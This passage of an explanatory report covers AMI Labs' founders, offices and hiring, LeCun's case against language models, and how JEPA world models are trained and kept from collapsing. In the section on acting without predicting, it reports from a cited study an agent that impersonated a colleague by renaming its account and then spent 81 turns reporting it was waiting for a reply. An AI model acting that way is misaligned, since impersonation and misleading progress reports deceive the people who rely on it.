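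Lin heads the Singapore office and is the founder the press mentions least. Lin earned a biology degree at Peking University and a doctorate at the National University of Singapore, according to French Tech Journal's *Min Lin*. Lin then did postdoctoral research at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and became a principal research scientist at Sea, the Singaporean company that later invested in AMI Labs.

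Lin's best-known paper, *Network In Network* (2013), proposed replacing the simple pattern detectors in a convolutional network with small neural networks. It also introduced global average pooling, which averages each detector's output over the whole image, leaving one number per detector. Many later image-recognition networks adopted this pooling method.

Lin's recent work has less to do with world models. The 2025 and 2026 papers listed by ML Anthology are mostly about language models, including how to train them through games and how to make them forget particular data. One exception is A0, a model for robot manipulation. Lin also helped build Sailor2, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages that Sea AI Lab presents as one of its main publications. Two of Lin's co-authors on Sailor2, Chao Du and Xinyi Wan, now work at AMI Labs in Singapore too. French Tech Journal describes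 Wan as a former engineering lead at Sea's laboratory. Experience with language models is still useful at AMI Labs, because much of the engineering needed to train a large model is the same whatever the model predicts.

The three scientific titles in Paris, New York and Montreal sound alike, and AMI Labs has not explained exactly how the jobs differ. French Tech Journal publishes an organisation chart, but it inferred the reporting lines from announcements and LinkedIn profiles.

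### Four offices

AMI Labs opened offices in Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore at the same time. In June 2026 French Tech Journal listed 27 people at the company. The table below sorts 26 of them by office and leaves out LeCun, who splits his time between Paris and New York.

| Office | People listed | In research or engineering | Senior people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | 5 | LeBrun, Solly, Fung |
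| New York | 10 | 9 | Xie |
| Montreal | 2 | 2 | Rabbat |
| Singapore | 4 | 4 | Lin |

The company is headquartered in Paris, where most of its management is based. Half of the people in the Paris row run the business, including Aurélia Bortone-Bouvet, a chief of staff who looks for industrial partners. Of the five in research or engineering, three were doctoral students. LeCun knows the city's researchers well. *Fortune* recounted that he persuaded Meta to open a FAIR laboratory there in 2015.

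The French state has welcomed the company. President Emmanuel Macron publicly pledged his support, according to Becher. In June the economy ministry added AMI Labs to the Next40, its list of the 40 most innovative French start-ups (Boursorama's *IA* (2026)). Bpifrance's investment is better evidence of commitment than the pledge or the listing, neither of which cost the state much.

The New York office had more research staff than any other. It is in SoHo, around the corner from the café where Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. NYU, a short walk away, supplies many of its recruits. Three NYU doctoral students joined as research interns in 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs Builds Its Next Research Bench Through Internships*. One of them, Raktim Gautam Goswami, had already spent nine months at FAIR working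 with LeCun on world models for robot hands. Another NYU researcher, Shengbang (Peter) Tong, defended his doctorate in April and joined the permanent staff in September.

AMI Labs is a French company, but it did much of its early research hiring in the United States. This conflicts little with LeCun's stated reasons for wanting to get away from Silicon Valley. He objected to its fixation on language models, and he has lived and taught in New York for decades.

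The Montreal office is small and mainly gives Rabbat a base near Mila and his former colleagues at FAIR. In *Advanced Machine Intelligence*, Montréal International, the agency that recruits foreign companies to the city, quotes him calling Montreal "one of the world's great AI research ecosystems".

The Singapore office has the clearest plan of the four. In March it had four staff in a WeWork building on Robinson Road and expected to have 20 within a year, according to The Star. They would start with research and building computing infrastructure for the whole company, then concentrate on bringing the technology to industrial partners, probably Asian manufacturers such as those SBVA hopes to introduce. The Singapore Economic Development Board republished the newspaper's story, in which LeCun praised Singapore.

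### Hiring since March

AMI Labs had about a dozen employees when it announced the round. Sacra put the number at roughly ten and reported a target of 30 to 50 within six months, or by September. In June, halfway through that period, the company had 27 names, three short of the target's lower end.

There is no official figure for the end of the year. After June, French Tech Journal profiled about two dozen more people who appear to have joined, not counting interns. That would bring the total to around 50. That estimate could be off by ten either way, because the journal relies on public profiles and some employees don't have one.

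The most significant research hire since the round is probably Mahmoud Assran, who joined in Montreal in October as a founding scientist (French Tech Journal). He was lead author on the I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 papers. David Fan and Matthew Muckley, who also co-wrote V-JEPA 2, were already in the New York office. AMI Labs has hired many of the people who know how to make the JEPA models work, though it did not buy the models from Meta.

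AMI Labs has had less success recruiting senior researchers from other leading laboratories. In August FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, found only two or three who met its criteria. It named Sanghyun Woo, from Google DeepMind, and Li Jing, formerly of OpenAI. Li leads pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of raw data. FutureSearch blamed competition among new laboratories for the same Europeans, and garden leave, when departing employees remain on their old employer's payroll and can't start work for a rival.

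Hiring former colleagues is quick, and they already think JEPA is worth trying. But a company full of people who built the method may be slow to notice if it isn't working. Some recruits come from elsewhere. Brian Li, in Singapore, worked on world models at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Bingyi Kang, in New York, is known for Depth Anything, a series of models that estimate how far away things are in a photograph.

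The company has also been filling corporate jobs. It hired a head of people, who had worked at several software companies, and advertised for its first recruiter in the United States. Chloe Giraut-Pierron, who started in November 2025, before the company legally existed, became vice president of finance. French Tech Journal had reported no departures by about November 2026, although a well-funded company less than a year old would not normally have many.

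### Publishing and open code

AMI Labs promises on its website to work with academic researchers through "open publications and open source". In March LeCun told *The Straits Times* that "a big chunk of the research activity will be open", which would let the company keep some of it private. He said the company planned to publish its research and open-source its models, so outsiders could download and adapt them.

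LeCun held these views long before he had a company. He told the journalist Steven Levy that he had fought inside Meta to release Llama 2 openly. Openness also has practical benefits for AMI Labs. Academics want to keep publishing, and several of its researchers still hold university posts. In a GrabJobs advertisement, *AMI Scientist*, the company said it preferred candidates with a record of publications or major model releases and experience running open-source projects. LeCun admits that world models have not yet caught on in industry, but he expects published research to change that. His approach also looks less unusual as more outside laboratories adopt JEPA.

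The company's researchers have published a good deal since March, including LeWorldModel, which learns from raw pixels with an unusually simple training method, and LpWorldModel, which makes most of the numbers in each representation zero to try to simplify the predictor. Quentin Le Lidec, a researcher at AMI Labs, helped create an open-source platform for building and comparing world models. On 29 October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero, a frequent collaborator, posted a study comparing a small model with an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot (2026) covered the study for the French technology site Numerama in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*.

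It is hard to tell how much of this is AMI Labs' own work, because many of the authors are at universities and would have published anyway. French Tech Journal makes this point about Ying Wang, an NYU doctoral student and AMI Labs intern who was the lead author of two 2026 papers on planning with world models. The public record doesn't show that she did all of the work at the company.

The papers and the platform fulfil the promise to publish. The promise to open-source models is mostly untested, because as of early December 2026 AMI Labs does not appear to have released a large model of its own. The company loses little by giving away small research models while it has nothing to sell, but the decision will be harder once it has trained a model that a carmaker would pay for.

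LeCun said in March that AMI Labs already had prototypes with "some level of common sense". He said that they flag it as impossible when a thrown ball turns into a cube in a video. Outside researchers could easily check this claim if the company released a prototype.

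## LeCun's argument against language models

LeCun thinks LLMs are useful but will never reach human-level intelligence, though press reports often blur these two claims. In a 2024 podcast interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called autoregressive LLMs, which write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, "certainly useful" but said they lacked essential components of human-level intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture, he said it was "complete BS" to count on LLMs reaching human level (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)).

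LeCun makes separate arguments about data, errors, actions and the difference between text and video. Any of them could be wrong without affecting the others.

### The data a child takes in

LeCun's best-known argument compares what an LLM reads with what a small child sees. The Chinese site IT之家 reported his latest figures in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, each about three bytes long. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

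text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes

sight: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes = 115 trillion bytes

Both totals are close to 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. At 20 trillion tokens, the text comes to only 60 trillion bytes, and the child's total is 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as the text's.

LeCun explained the figure of 2 megabytes a second in a keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision in September 2026. Each eye has about a million nerve fibres running to the brain, and each fibre carries about one byte a second. The transcript in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026) gives the child's waking time as 60,000 hours. This must be a slip, since four years contain only about 35,000 hours. He also said a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text, which is correct for 20 trillion words at 285 words a minute, eight hours a day.

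In the 2024 interview, LeCun assumed a training set of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. The child's 115 terabytes of visual data would have been nearly six times as much. Training sets have since grown and the gap has almost closed, so LeCun can now claim only that a child gets about as much data as an LLM, of a different kind. To conclude that text is not enough, he also has to assume that the visual data contains something essential that the text lacks.

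Bytes are a poor measure of how much someone can learn from data. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes and learns almost nothing, while 7.2 gigabytes of text would fill thousands of books. LeCun accepts that video is repetitive but considers this an advantage, because a system can only learn to predict data that contains regular patterns (TeamDay summarises his answer in *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*). His answer is reasonable, but it makes the byte count irrelevant. Children born blind also weaken the calculation, since they develop human intelligence without any of the 115 terabytes of visual data. They do have touch and hearing, so they don't show that text alone would be enough.

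The leading models now train on images and video as well as text, and LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that LLMs capture the knowledge in all three (Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). His conclusion that nobody will reach human-level AI by training only on text could therefore be true without applying to current systems. His case against those systems depends on his argument that they learn from video in the wrong way.

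### How errors build up

LeCun (2024) put another argument on a slide at Harvard, under the claim that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed". He repeated the claim at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and that these errors are independent. Then:

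chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer is entirely correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on the slide.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument rests on three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, the errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. LeCun admitted in the 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

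In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that every token matters equally. They distinguish a few "key" tokens, such as facts and logical operators, from the many that grammar and context almost dictate. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right. The answer is then correct 82% of the time. But the studies they cite found that about 9% of tokens are key. At that share, the answer would have 90 key tokens and be correct 40% of the time. If the share stayed fixed as answers got longer, the chance of a correct answer would still fall exponentially, only more slowly. Their rebuttal therefore depends on key tokens making up a smaller share of longer answers, which they present as a hypothesis.

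A stronger objection to LeCun's argument is that models can recover from mistakes. If a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but, once wrong, has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and fixing the mistake, its chance of being on course levels off at 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%, rather than falling towards zero, however long the task. Models that reason in writing can correct themselves in this way. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that a model can write down a wrong answer, then revise it and finish with the right one.

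Outside checks help even more. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, an old problem about the corners and edges of many-dimensional shapes, and it passed the proof checker Lean (Sophie Huiberts, 2026, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*). One bad step can ruin a proof, and LeCun's formula makes a long, correct output like this nearly impossible, so the formula is wrong as a general law about LLMs.

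The argument better describes agents, programs in which an LLM takes many actions in a row. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, compared models with people on software and research tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in METR's 2025 results, models nearly always succeeded at tasks that take a skilled person under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time at tasks that take over four hours. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports a similar drop in tasks that involved controlling a body. As researchers lengthened these tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96% to 4%.

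Those models are from 2025, and the length of task that the models METR tested could finish in half of their attempts had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. LeCun's own formula allows for this, since cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps at which half the attempts succeed from about 70 to about 700. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point that small gains in accuracy at each step allow much longer tasks. It also reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so errors are not independent, but this dependence hurts the models. Letting a model "think" before it acts reduced the effect.

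LeCun's formula implies that an agent's risk of failure is the same at each step. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that a constant risk fitted METR's data, but concluded in 2026 that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that one can't tell from METR's success curves whether the risk changes during a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per minute and half carry 1%. The average risk starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, and the average risk among the remaining attempts is 1.5%, even though the risk never changed within any task.

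Zhao then compared repeated attempts at the same tasks. For five frontier models in METR's earlier data, the results suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task, though this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found a rising risk. Some agents may therefore do worse on long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, even though the formula's assumptions are wrong.

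*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. The study used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs by older agent systems. The original error typically came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the failures, the record already contained evidence against the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. This shows that agents able to correct an error don't always do so, but because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often they do.

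### Acting without predicting

LeCun also objects to how LLM agents choose actions. In Seoul he said that any system acting in the physical or digital world must be able to predict the consequences of what it does. Otherwise nobody can be sure that it will behave safely or finish the task (Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). At Brown he said that almost no current agents could do this, and that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

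Wang and colleagues describe a run that LeCun could have used as an example. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

If asked beforehand whether renaming an account would make the real Alex answer, almost any modern LLM would say no. The agent probably had the knowledge to predict the result, but nothing in its procedure made it use that knowledge. LeCun's claim that agents can't predict outcomes is therefore too strong. He has a stronger case when he says that nothing in an ordinary LLM forces it to predict before acting, whereas his own design does. Developers can add a prediction step to an LLM agent by making it write down what it expects before it acts, then compare that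 with the result.

Software agents also have an easy substitute for prediction, because they can run a program in a test environment, see what breaks and undo the change. A controller in a chemical plant can't safely test an action that might cause an explosion. LeCun's objection is therefore much stronger in industrial settings than in programming, and factories and industrial processes are the markets he has in mind for AMI Labs. Even so, prediction alone wouldn't make a system safe, since the system could predict harm and still act if its goals allowed it.

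### From words to video

LeCun also argues that a method that works for words won't work for the physical world. An LLM with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens needs only 100,000 numbers to give every possible next token a probability. But there are about 10^24,082 possible images of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, too many for any computer to list a probability for each.

Some researchers get around this by cutting images into small squares and treating each square like a word. LeCun told Manyika that "frankly, it doesn't work that well" (LeCun and Manyika) because much of what happens next in a video isn't in the earlier frames. He had spent more than ten years on prediction from video and was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

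His opponents can reply that a model doesn't need to list every possible frame. Video generators produce one plausible continuation without computing the probabilities of all the others. LeCun answers that these generators merely invent the details, and he thinks trying to predict pixels wastes most of the effort. At the RAISE Summit he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensor readings (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*).

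That is an exaggeration, since he also says that LLMs capture knowledge from images and video. But he has a point about where they fail. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a test of questions that people find easy, Kelly and colleagues at Google found that weak visual perception accounted for most of the models' mistakes.

Robots are better evidence for his argument. LeCun often says that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without any training, and that no robot can. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but no car can drive itself everywhere a person can. In his keynote, he said that today's most capable driverless cars rely on world models that engineers built by hand, not just on imitating human drivers.

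LeCun thinks the bodies of household robots are already good enough and the intelligence is missing, though poor hands or high prices could also explain why these robots are lagging. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said much the same in August 2026, when he called weak generalisation, the inability to cope with unfamiliar situations, the biggest bottleneck for robots (文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI"下一个必争之地"会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026)). Wang has some reason to blame the software because his company sells robot bodies, but he would also profit from saying that the problem was solved.

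In his keynote, LeCun cited Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation that chess and calculus are easier for computers than things any animal can do. This gap is older than LLMs, and no approach to AI has closed it, including his own so far. The lack of a household robot therefore can't by itself show that LLMs are to blame.

### Mathematics and software

The evidence most awkward for LeCun's argument comes from mathematics. In May 2026, six months before the Hirsch result, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported. In October, LeCun exempted mathematics and software development from his claim that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated (박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

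One of LeCun's explanations is that LLMs are good at predictable sequences, such as code and proofs. This explanation is weak, because a disproof that escaped mathematicians for 80 years was not predictable in any ordinary sense.

He gave Manyika a better explanation. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so the system can generate many attempts, grade them itself and learn from the good ones. In most other fields, a person has to grade them. This explains why LLM-based systems improved so quickly at mathematics and programming but not at housework. It also suggests that they could improve in other fields if somebody found an easy and reliable way to check their work. A good simulator might do that for some robot tasks.

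In his keynote, LeCun defined intelligence as the ability to handle a new situation, rather than a store of knowledge and practised skills. Solving an open problem meets that definition, at least within mathematics. He would also measure how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn quickly. People are still well ahead on those measures, at least for physical tasks.

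### What would count against him

LeCun agrees that LLMs are useful, so showing their usefulness doesn't refute his claim about human-level intelligence. More proofs and better chatbots wouldn't settle it either. His position is hard to test partly because he describes systems that generate many answers and pick the best as "no longer pure LLMs". If he credits every success to what engineers added to the LLM, no result could prove him wrong.

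A fair test of LeCun's argument would have to let engineers add cameras, tools or search procedures to a language model. The core would still have to be a large model that learned mainly by predicting tokens, and the system could not include a separate component that, like a JEPA, predicts one representation from another. It would be strong evidence against LeCun if such a system could do one of the tasks he uses as examples, such as clearing the table and loading the dishwasher in a home it had never seen, or learning to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Success after millions of demonstrations of the same job would be much weaker evidence, because he objects to how slowly machines learn as well as to what they can't do.

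If language models don't pass these tests soon, that wouldn't prove LeCun right. He told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, so his critics can fairly ask for as much time.

The two approaches may also merge. In October Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed that factory robots combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements (김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). Developers usually build vision-language-action models on a language model. If the combination worked, LeCun would be right that LLMs need something more, but wrong to have told researchers in his keynote to stop working on them.

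## How a JEPA learns to predict

To train a JEPA, engineers hide part of the data and have a network predict a representation of what they hid. The hidden part can be a patch of a photograph, the next second of a video, or the image a robot's camera records after its arm moves.

### The parts and the loss

Call the visible part *x* and the hidden part *y*. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder *E* turns *x* into a representation *E*(*x*), a list of, say, 192 numbers.
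2. The same encoder, or a copy of it, turns *y* into *E*(*y*).
3. The predictor *P* takes *E*(*x*) and outputs its estimate of *E*(*y*), written *P*(*E*(*x*)).
4. The training program measures the error and slightly adjusts the networks' weights to reduce it.

The number that training tries to make small is the loss:

*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖² + *λR*

The double bars with the small 2 mean squaring the difference between each pair of numbers and adding up the results. If representations had only two numbers, and the predictor produced (2.0, 0.5) when *E*(*y*) was (1.8, 0.9), the first term would be 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. *R* is a penalty that rises when the representations become too alike. Engineers set the number *λ* to decide how much that penalty counts.

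The predictor often has a further input, *z*, such as the position of a hidden patch in a photograph or, in an action-conditioned world model, the action. Both are known, but LeCun's 2022 paper also allowed for an unobserved *z*, called a latent variable. In one of his examples, a car comes to a fork in the road, and the video so far doesn't show which way the driver will turn. A predictor that can give only one answer minimises its squared error by averaging the two possibilities, which puts the car on the grass between the roads. A latent variable with the values "left" and "right" lets the predictor give two sensible answers, and training scores the one closer to what happened.

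The unobserved variable *z* has to carry very little information. If *z* were a list of 192 numbers, training could set it equal to *E*(*y*) and the predictor could copy it, giving zero error without using *x*. Two of the models described below, I-JEPA and LeWorldModel, avoid this problem by having no unobserved variable. They make one prediction even when several outcomes are possible, so they don't test this part of LeCun's design.

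Other world models also predict representations. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) traces one family of them to a 2018 model by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which compressed each image into a compact state and predicted the next state. Unlike a JEPA, this model trained its compressing network to rebuild the image from the state, which rewarded keeping every visible detail.

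### Why pixels make a poor target

Suppose a video has 100 features that all vary equally, each with a variance of 1. One of them, the position of a ball, follows from the earlier frames. The other 99, such as the flicker of individual leaves, are pure noise. A model that has learned nothing does best by always guessing the average, while a perfect model gets the ball right and still has to guess the average for everything else:

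untrained model's squared error: 100 × 1 = 100

perfect model's squared error: (1 × 0) + (99 × 1) = 99

The perfect predictor still has 99% of the original error. Learning the one thing that matters improved the loss by only 1%.

A gain that small is easy to confuse with luck. Suppose the model predicts each feature by linear regression from 10 numbers describing the earlier frames, and trains on 1,000 clips. Some of those numbers will correlate with the noise by chance, so the regression will seem to explain about 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, of each noise feature. Over 99 features, this lowers the training error by 0.99, almost as much as learning where the ball goes. The false gain vanishes on new clips. With a million training clips, it would be only about 0.001. Enough data can therefore overcome this problem, which helps explain why large video generators work as well as they do.

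Now suppose the encoder keeps the ball's position and drops the rest. The untrained model's error is 1 and the perfect model's is 0, so learning to predict the position removes all of the error instead of 1% of it.

Training pushes the encoder to drop noise features, because each one in the representation adds 1 to the prediction error. But if *R* required the representation to have 100 numbers that all varied independently, the encoder would have to fill 99 of them with noise, since it would have nothing else to encode.

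The example is deliberately extreme, since neighbouring frames of a real video are mostly alike. Assran, Duval and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on real photographs in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture*. They trained one version of their model, I-JEPA, to predict representations and another to predict pixels. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using 12 or 13 labelled images of each kind of object. The version that predicted representations got 66.9% of test images right, compared with 40.7% for the version that predicted pixels, even though the pixel version had trained for longer.

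Which details a network can ignore depends on the task. Ignoring detail helps it recognise objects, but MAE, a model that rebuilds pixels, beat I-JEPA by 90.5% to 86.7% at counting objects in simple computer-drawn scenes. The flicker of leaves is irrelevant to a self-driving car but useful for estimating wind speed from a video of trees.

The encoder may also drop something useful. If a full cup and an empty one have the same representation, a robot will predict the same result from tipping either one. The first term of the loss doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the encoder for keeping what is easy to predict, whether or not it is useful.

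### Collapse

Training a JEPA changes both the prediction and the target it is compared with, so the network can predict perfectly without learning anything. If the encoder outputs 192 zeros for every input, the predictor can output 192 zeros too, and the first term of the loss is exactly zero. A pixel predictor can't fail this way because its target is the real image, which training can't alter.

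*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representations still vary but only in a few directions. For example, if all 192 numbers were copies of the ball's horizontal position, they would hold no more information than one number. The paper compares the search for safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

Contrastive methods, one family of safeguards, push the representations of unrelated inputs apart. LeCun argued against them in 2022 because the number of examples they need can, at worst, grow exponentially with the length of the representation. JEPA researchers have mostly used the three remedies below.

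### A slowly updated copy of the encoder

I-JEPA has two encoders with the same structure. The context encoder handles *x* and the target encoder handles *y*. Training adjusts the context encoder in the usual way. It never adjusts the target encoder to make the prediction easier, a rule called stop-gradient. Instead, after each step the program moves the target encoder's weights slightly towards the context encoder's:

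new target weights = *m* × old target weights + (1 − *m*) × context weights

If *m* is 0.996, the copy closes 0.4% of the gap at each step and would need about 173 steps to close half of it. The loss has no *R*. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026), a study of this family of methods, describes the asymmetry between the two sides as central to preventing collapse.

The method works well in practice, but researchers only partly understand why. Two encoders that output only zeros would have a loss of zero, so the formula doesn't rule out collapse, though training doesn't usually lead to it. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) states that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined loss.

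The moving target also makes training hard to monitor, because the loss can go up while the representation improves. Balestriero and LeCun report that in recent JEPAs the loss is a poor guide to how useful the result will be, and engineers have to check by testing the network on labelled data, which self-supervised learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Variance and covariance penalties

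The second remedy puts the requirement into the loss. Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun proposed it in 2021 under the name VICReg, for variance-invariance-covariance regularisation. The program takes a batch of inputs and looks at each of the *d* numbers in their representations. Let *s*ⱼ be the standard deviation of the *j*th number across the batch, and *c*ᵢⱼ the covariance of the *i*th and *j*th numbers, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Then:

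variance penalty = (1/*d*) × the sum over all *j* of max(0, 1 − *s*ⱼ)

covariance penalty = (1/*d*) × the sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j* of *c*ᵢⱼ²

*R* is a weighted sum of the variance and covariance penalties. Under complete collapse, every *s*ⱼ is 0 and the variance penalty is 1, its maximum. In a simple kind of dimensional collapse, a representation has two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is a copy of the first. The variance penalty is then 0, but *c*₁₂ and *c*₂₁ are both 1, so the covariance penalty is 1.

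Covariance only detects straight-line relationships, so the penalties can miss other kinds. Suppose the first number, *u*, is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a coin toss decides whether the second is *u* or −*u*. On a graph, the points form an X. Both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and their covariance is 0, so both penalties are zero, but the first number still determines the second except for its sign.

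VICReg is also hard to tune in a world model, where engineers tend to add terms to it. PLDM, an earlier JEPA world model, has a loss with seven terms and six adjustable weights. Testing every combination of ten values for each weight would take a million training runs.

### The Gaussian regulariser

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, specifies the whole distribution that the representations should have. The target is an isotropic Gaussian. Each number in a representation should follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others, so that the representations are spread equally in every direction.

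They chose it because engineers usually train an encoder before they know its eventual task. Suppose someone later fits a linear formula to a representation made of two numbers. The uncertainty in the fitted formula is proportional to 1 divided by the first number's variance plus 1 divided by the second's. If both variances are 1, that sum is 2. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, it is 10.5. An even spread is therefore the safest choice for an unknown task. This argument supports only equal variances. Balestriero and LeCun justify the bell curve with a second proof, about methods that predict from an input's nearest neighbours.

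Checking directly whether points in 192 dimensions follow a Gaussian is slow, so the penalty, called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), checks one-dimensional projections instead. The program picks a random direction and projects each of the batch's *N* representations onto it, which gives one number *h* per input. It then compares the distribution of those numbers with a standard bell curve. It repeats this for hundreds of other directions, drawing new ones at every training step. By a 1936 theorem of Harald Cramér and Herman Wold, two distributions are identical if their projections match in every direction.

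The X-shaped loophole shows why this helps. Along the diagonal, the shadow of (*u*, *u*) is about 1.41*u*, while the shadow of (*u*, −*u*) is always 0. Half of the shadows are therefore exactly 0, so the shadows don't form a bell curve.

For the comparison itself, SIGReg uses the Epps–Pulley test:

*T* = *N* × ∫ |*φ*(*t*) − *e*^(−*t*²/2)|² *w*(*t*) d*t*

Here *φ*(*t*) is the average of *e*^(*ith*) over the batch, where *i* is the square root of −1. This wraps the number line around a circle at a speed set by *t* and averages the points' positions. For a standard bell curve, that average is *e*^(−*t*²/2), or 0.135 at *t* = 2. If the encoder has collapsed and every *h* is 0, the average is 1 at every *t*, and the penalty is large. The weight *w*(*t*) shrinks as *t* grows to keep the total finite. *R* is the average of *T* over all directions.

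With SIGReg in the loss, LeJEPA needs no slow copy or stop-gradient. For still images, it doesn't need a predictor either, and training makes the representations of different crops of the same photograph more similar. The loss tracks the quality of the learned representations, with a rank correlation of about 85% (100% would be perfect), so engineers can compare training runs without labelled data.

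LeJEPA is guaranteed to prevent collapse only in the limit of unlimited directions and data, although Balestriero and LeCun say it "eliminates collapse by construction". Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for partly collapsed batches that would pass SIGReg's test. With 64-dimensional representations and batches of 256, the test accepted every batch they found that used only 48 dimensions, and 90% of those that used only 32. Adding more directions didn't help, but larger batches did, because they reduce the sampling noise that can hide a collapse. Das and Chaudhari also found that, throughout training, real LeJEPA encoders use far fewer dimensions than they have. The encoders still work despite this partial collapse.

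Das and Chaudhari also argue that the Gaussian is the wrong target. In an isotropic Gaussian, a representation's length is independent of its direction. But the prediction term favours short representations for ambiguous images, whose crops are hard to match, and these representations tend to lie in particular directions, between two categories. The two terms of the loss therefore conflict. Enforcing the Gaussian more strictly raised accuracy on a 100-category image test from 78.9% to 80.0%, and no longer requiring length and direction to be independent raised it further, to 81.0%.

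*Rectified LpJEPA*, which LeCun co-wrote with Kuang, Dagade and others, objects that Gaussian targets favour dense representations, in which nearly every number is active, and proposes a target that allows many zeros. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) supports the Gaussian target. It proves that LeJEPA can recover the true variables of certain simple worlds, such as an object's position, up to a linear formula. The proof covers worlds that follow fixed statistics and change by adding random noise, and among these the guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian. The theorem is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't cover most of what a robot meets. Whether a door is open or shut, for example, is not a Gaussian variable.

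### How LeWorldModel trains

LeWorldModel, from March 2026, uses SIGReg to train an action-conditioned world model from raw video. The model has about 15 million weights and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It learns from recordings of simulated robots and other agents. Each recording is a series of images with the actions taken between them. The recordings have no labels or rewards, and the agents don't need to have acted well, as long as they tried enough different things.

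Each pass through the training loop has five steps:

1. The program draws 128 short sequences. Each has four frames, with a block of five small actions per frame.
2. The encoder turns each frame, which has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, into a representation of 192 numbers.
3. The predictor takes the representations and actions up to each moment and predicts the next frame's representation. A mask stops it from seeing later frames.
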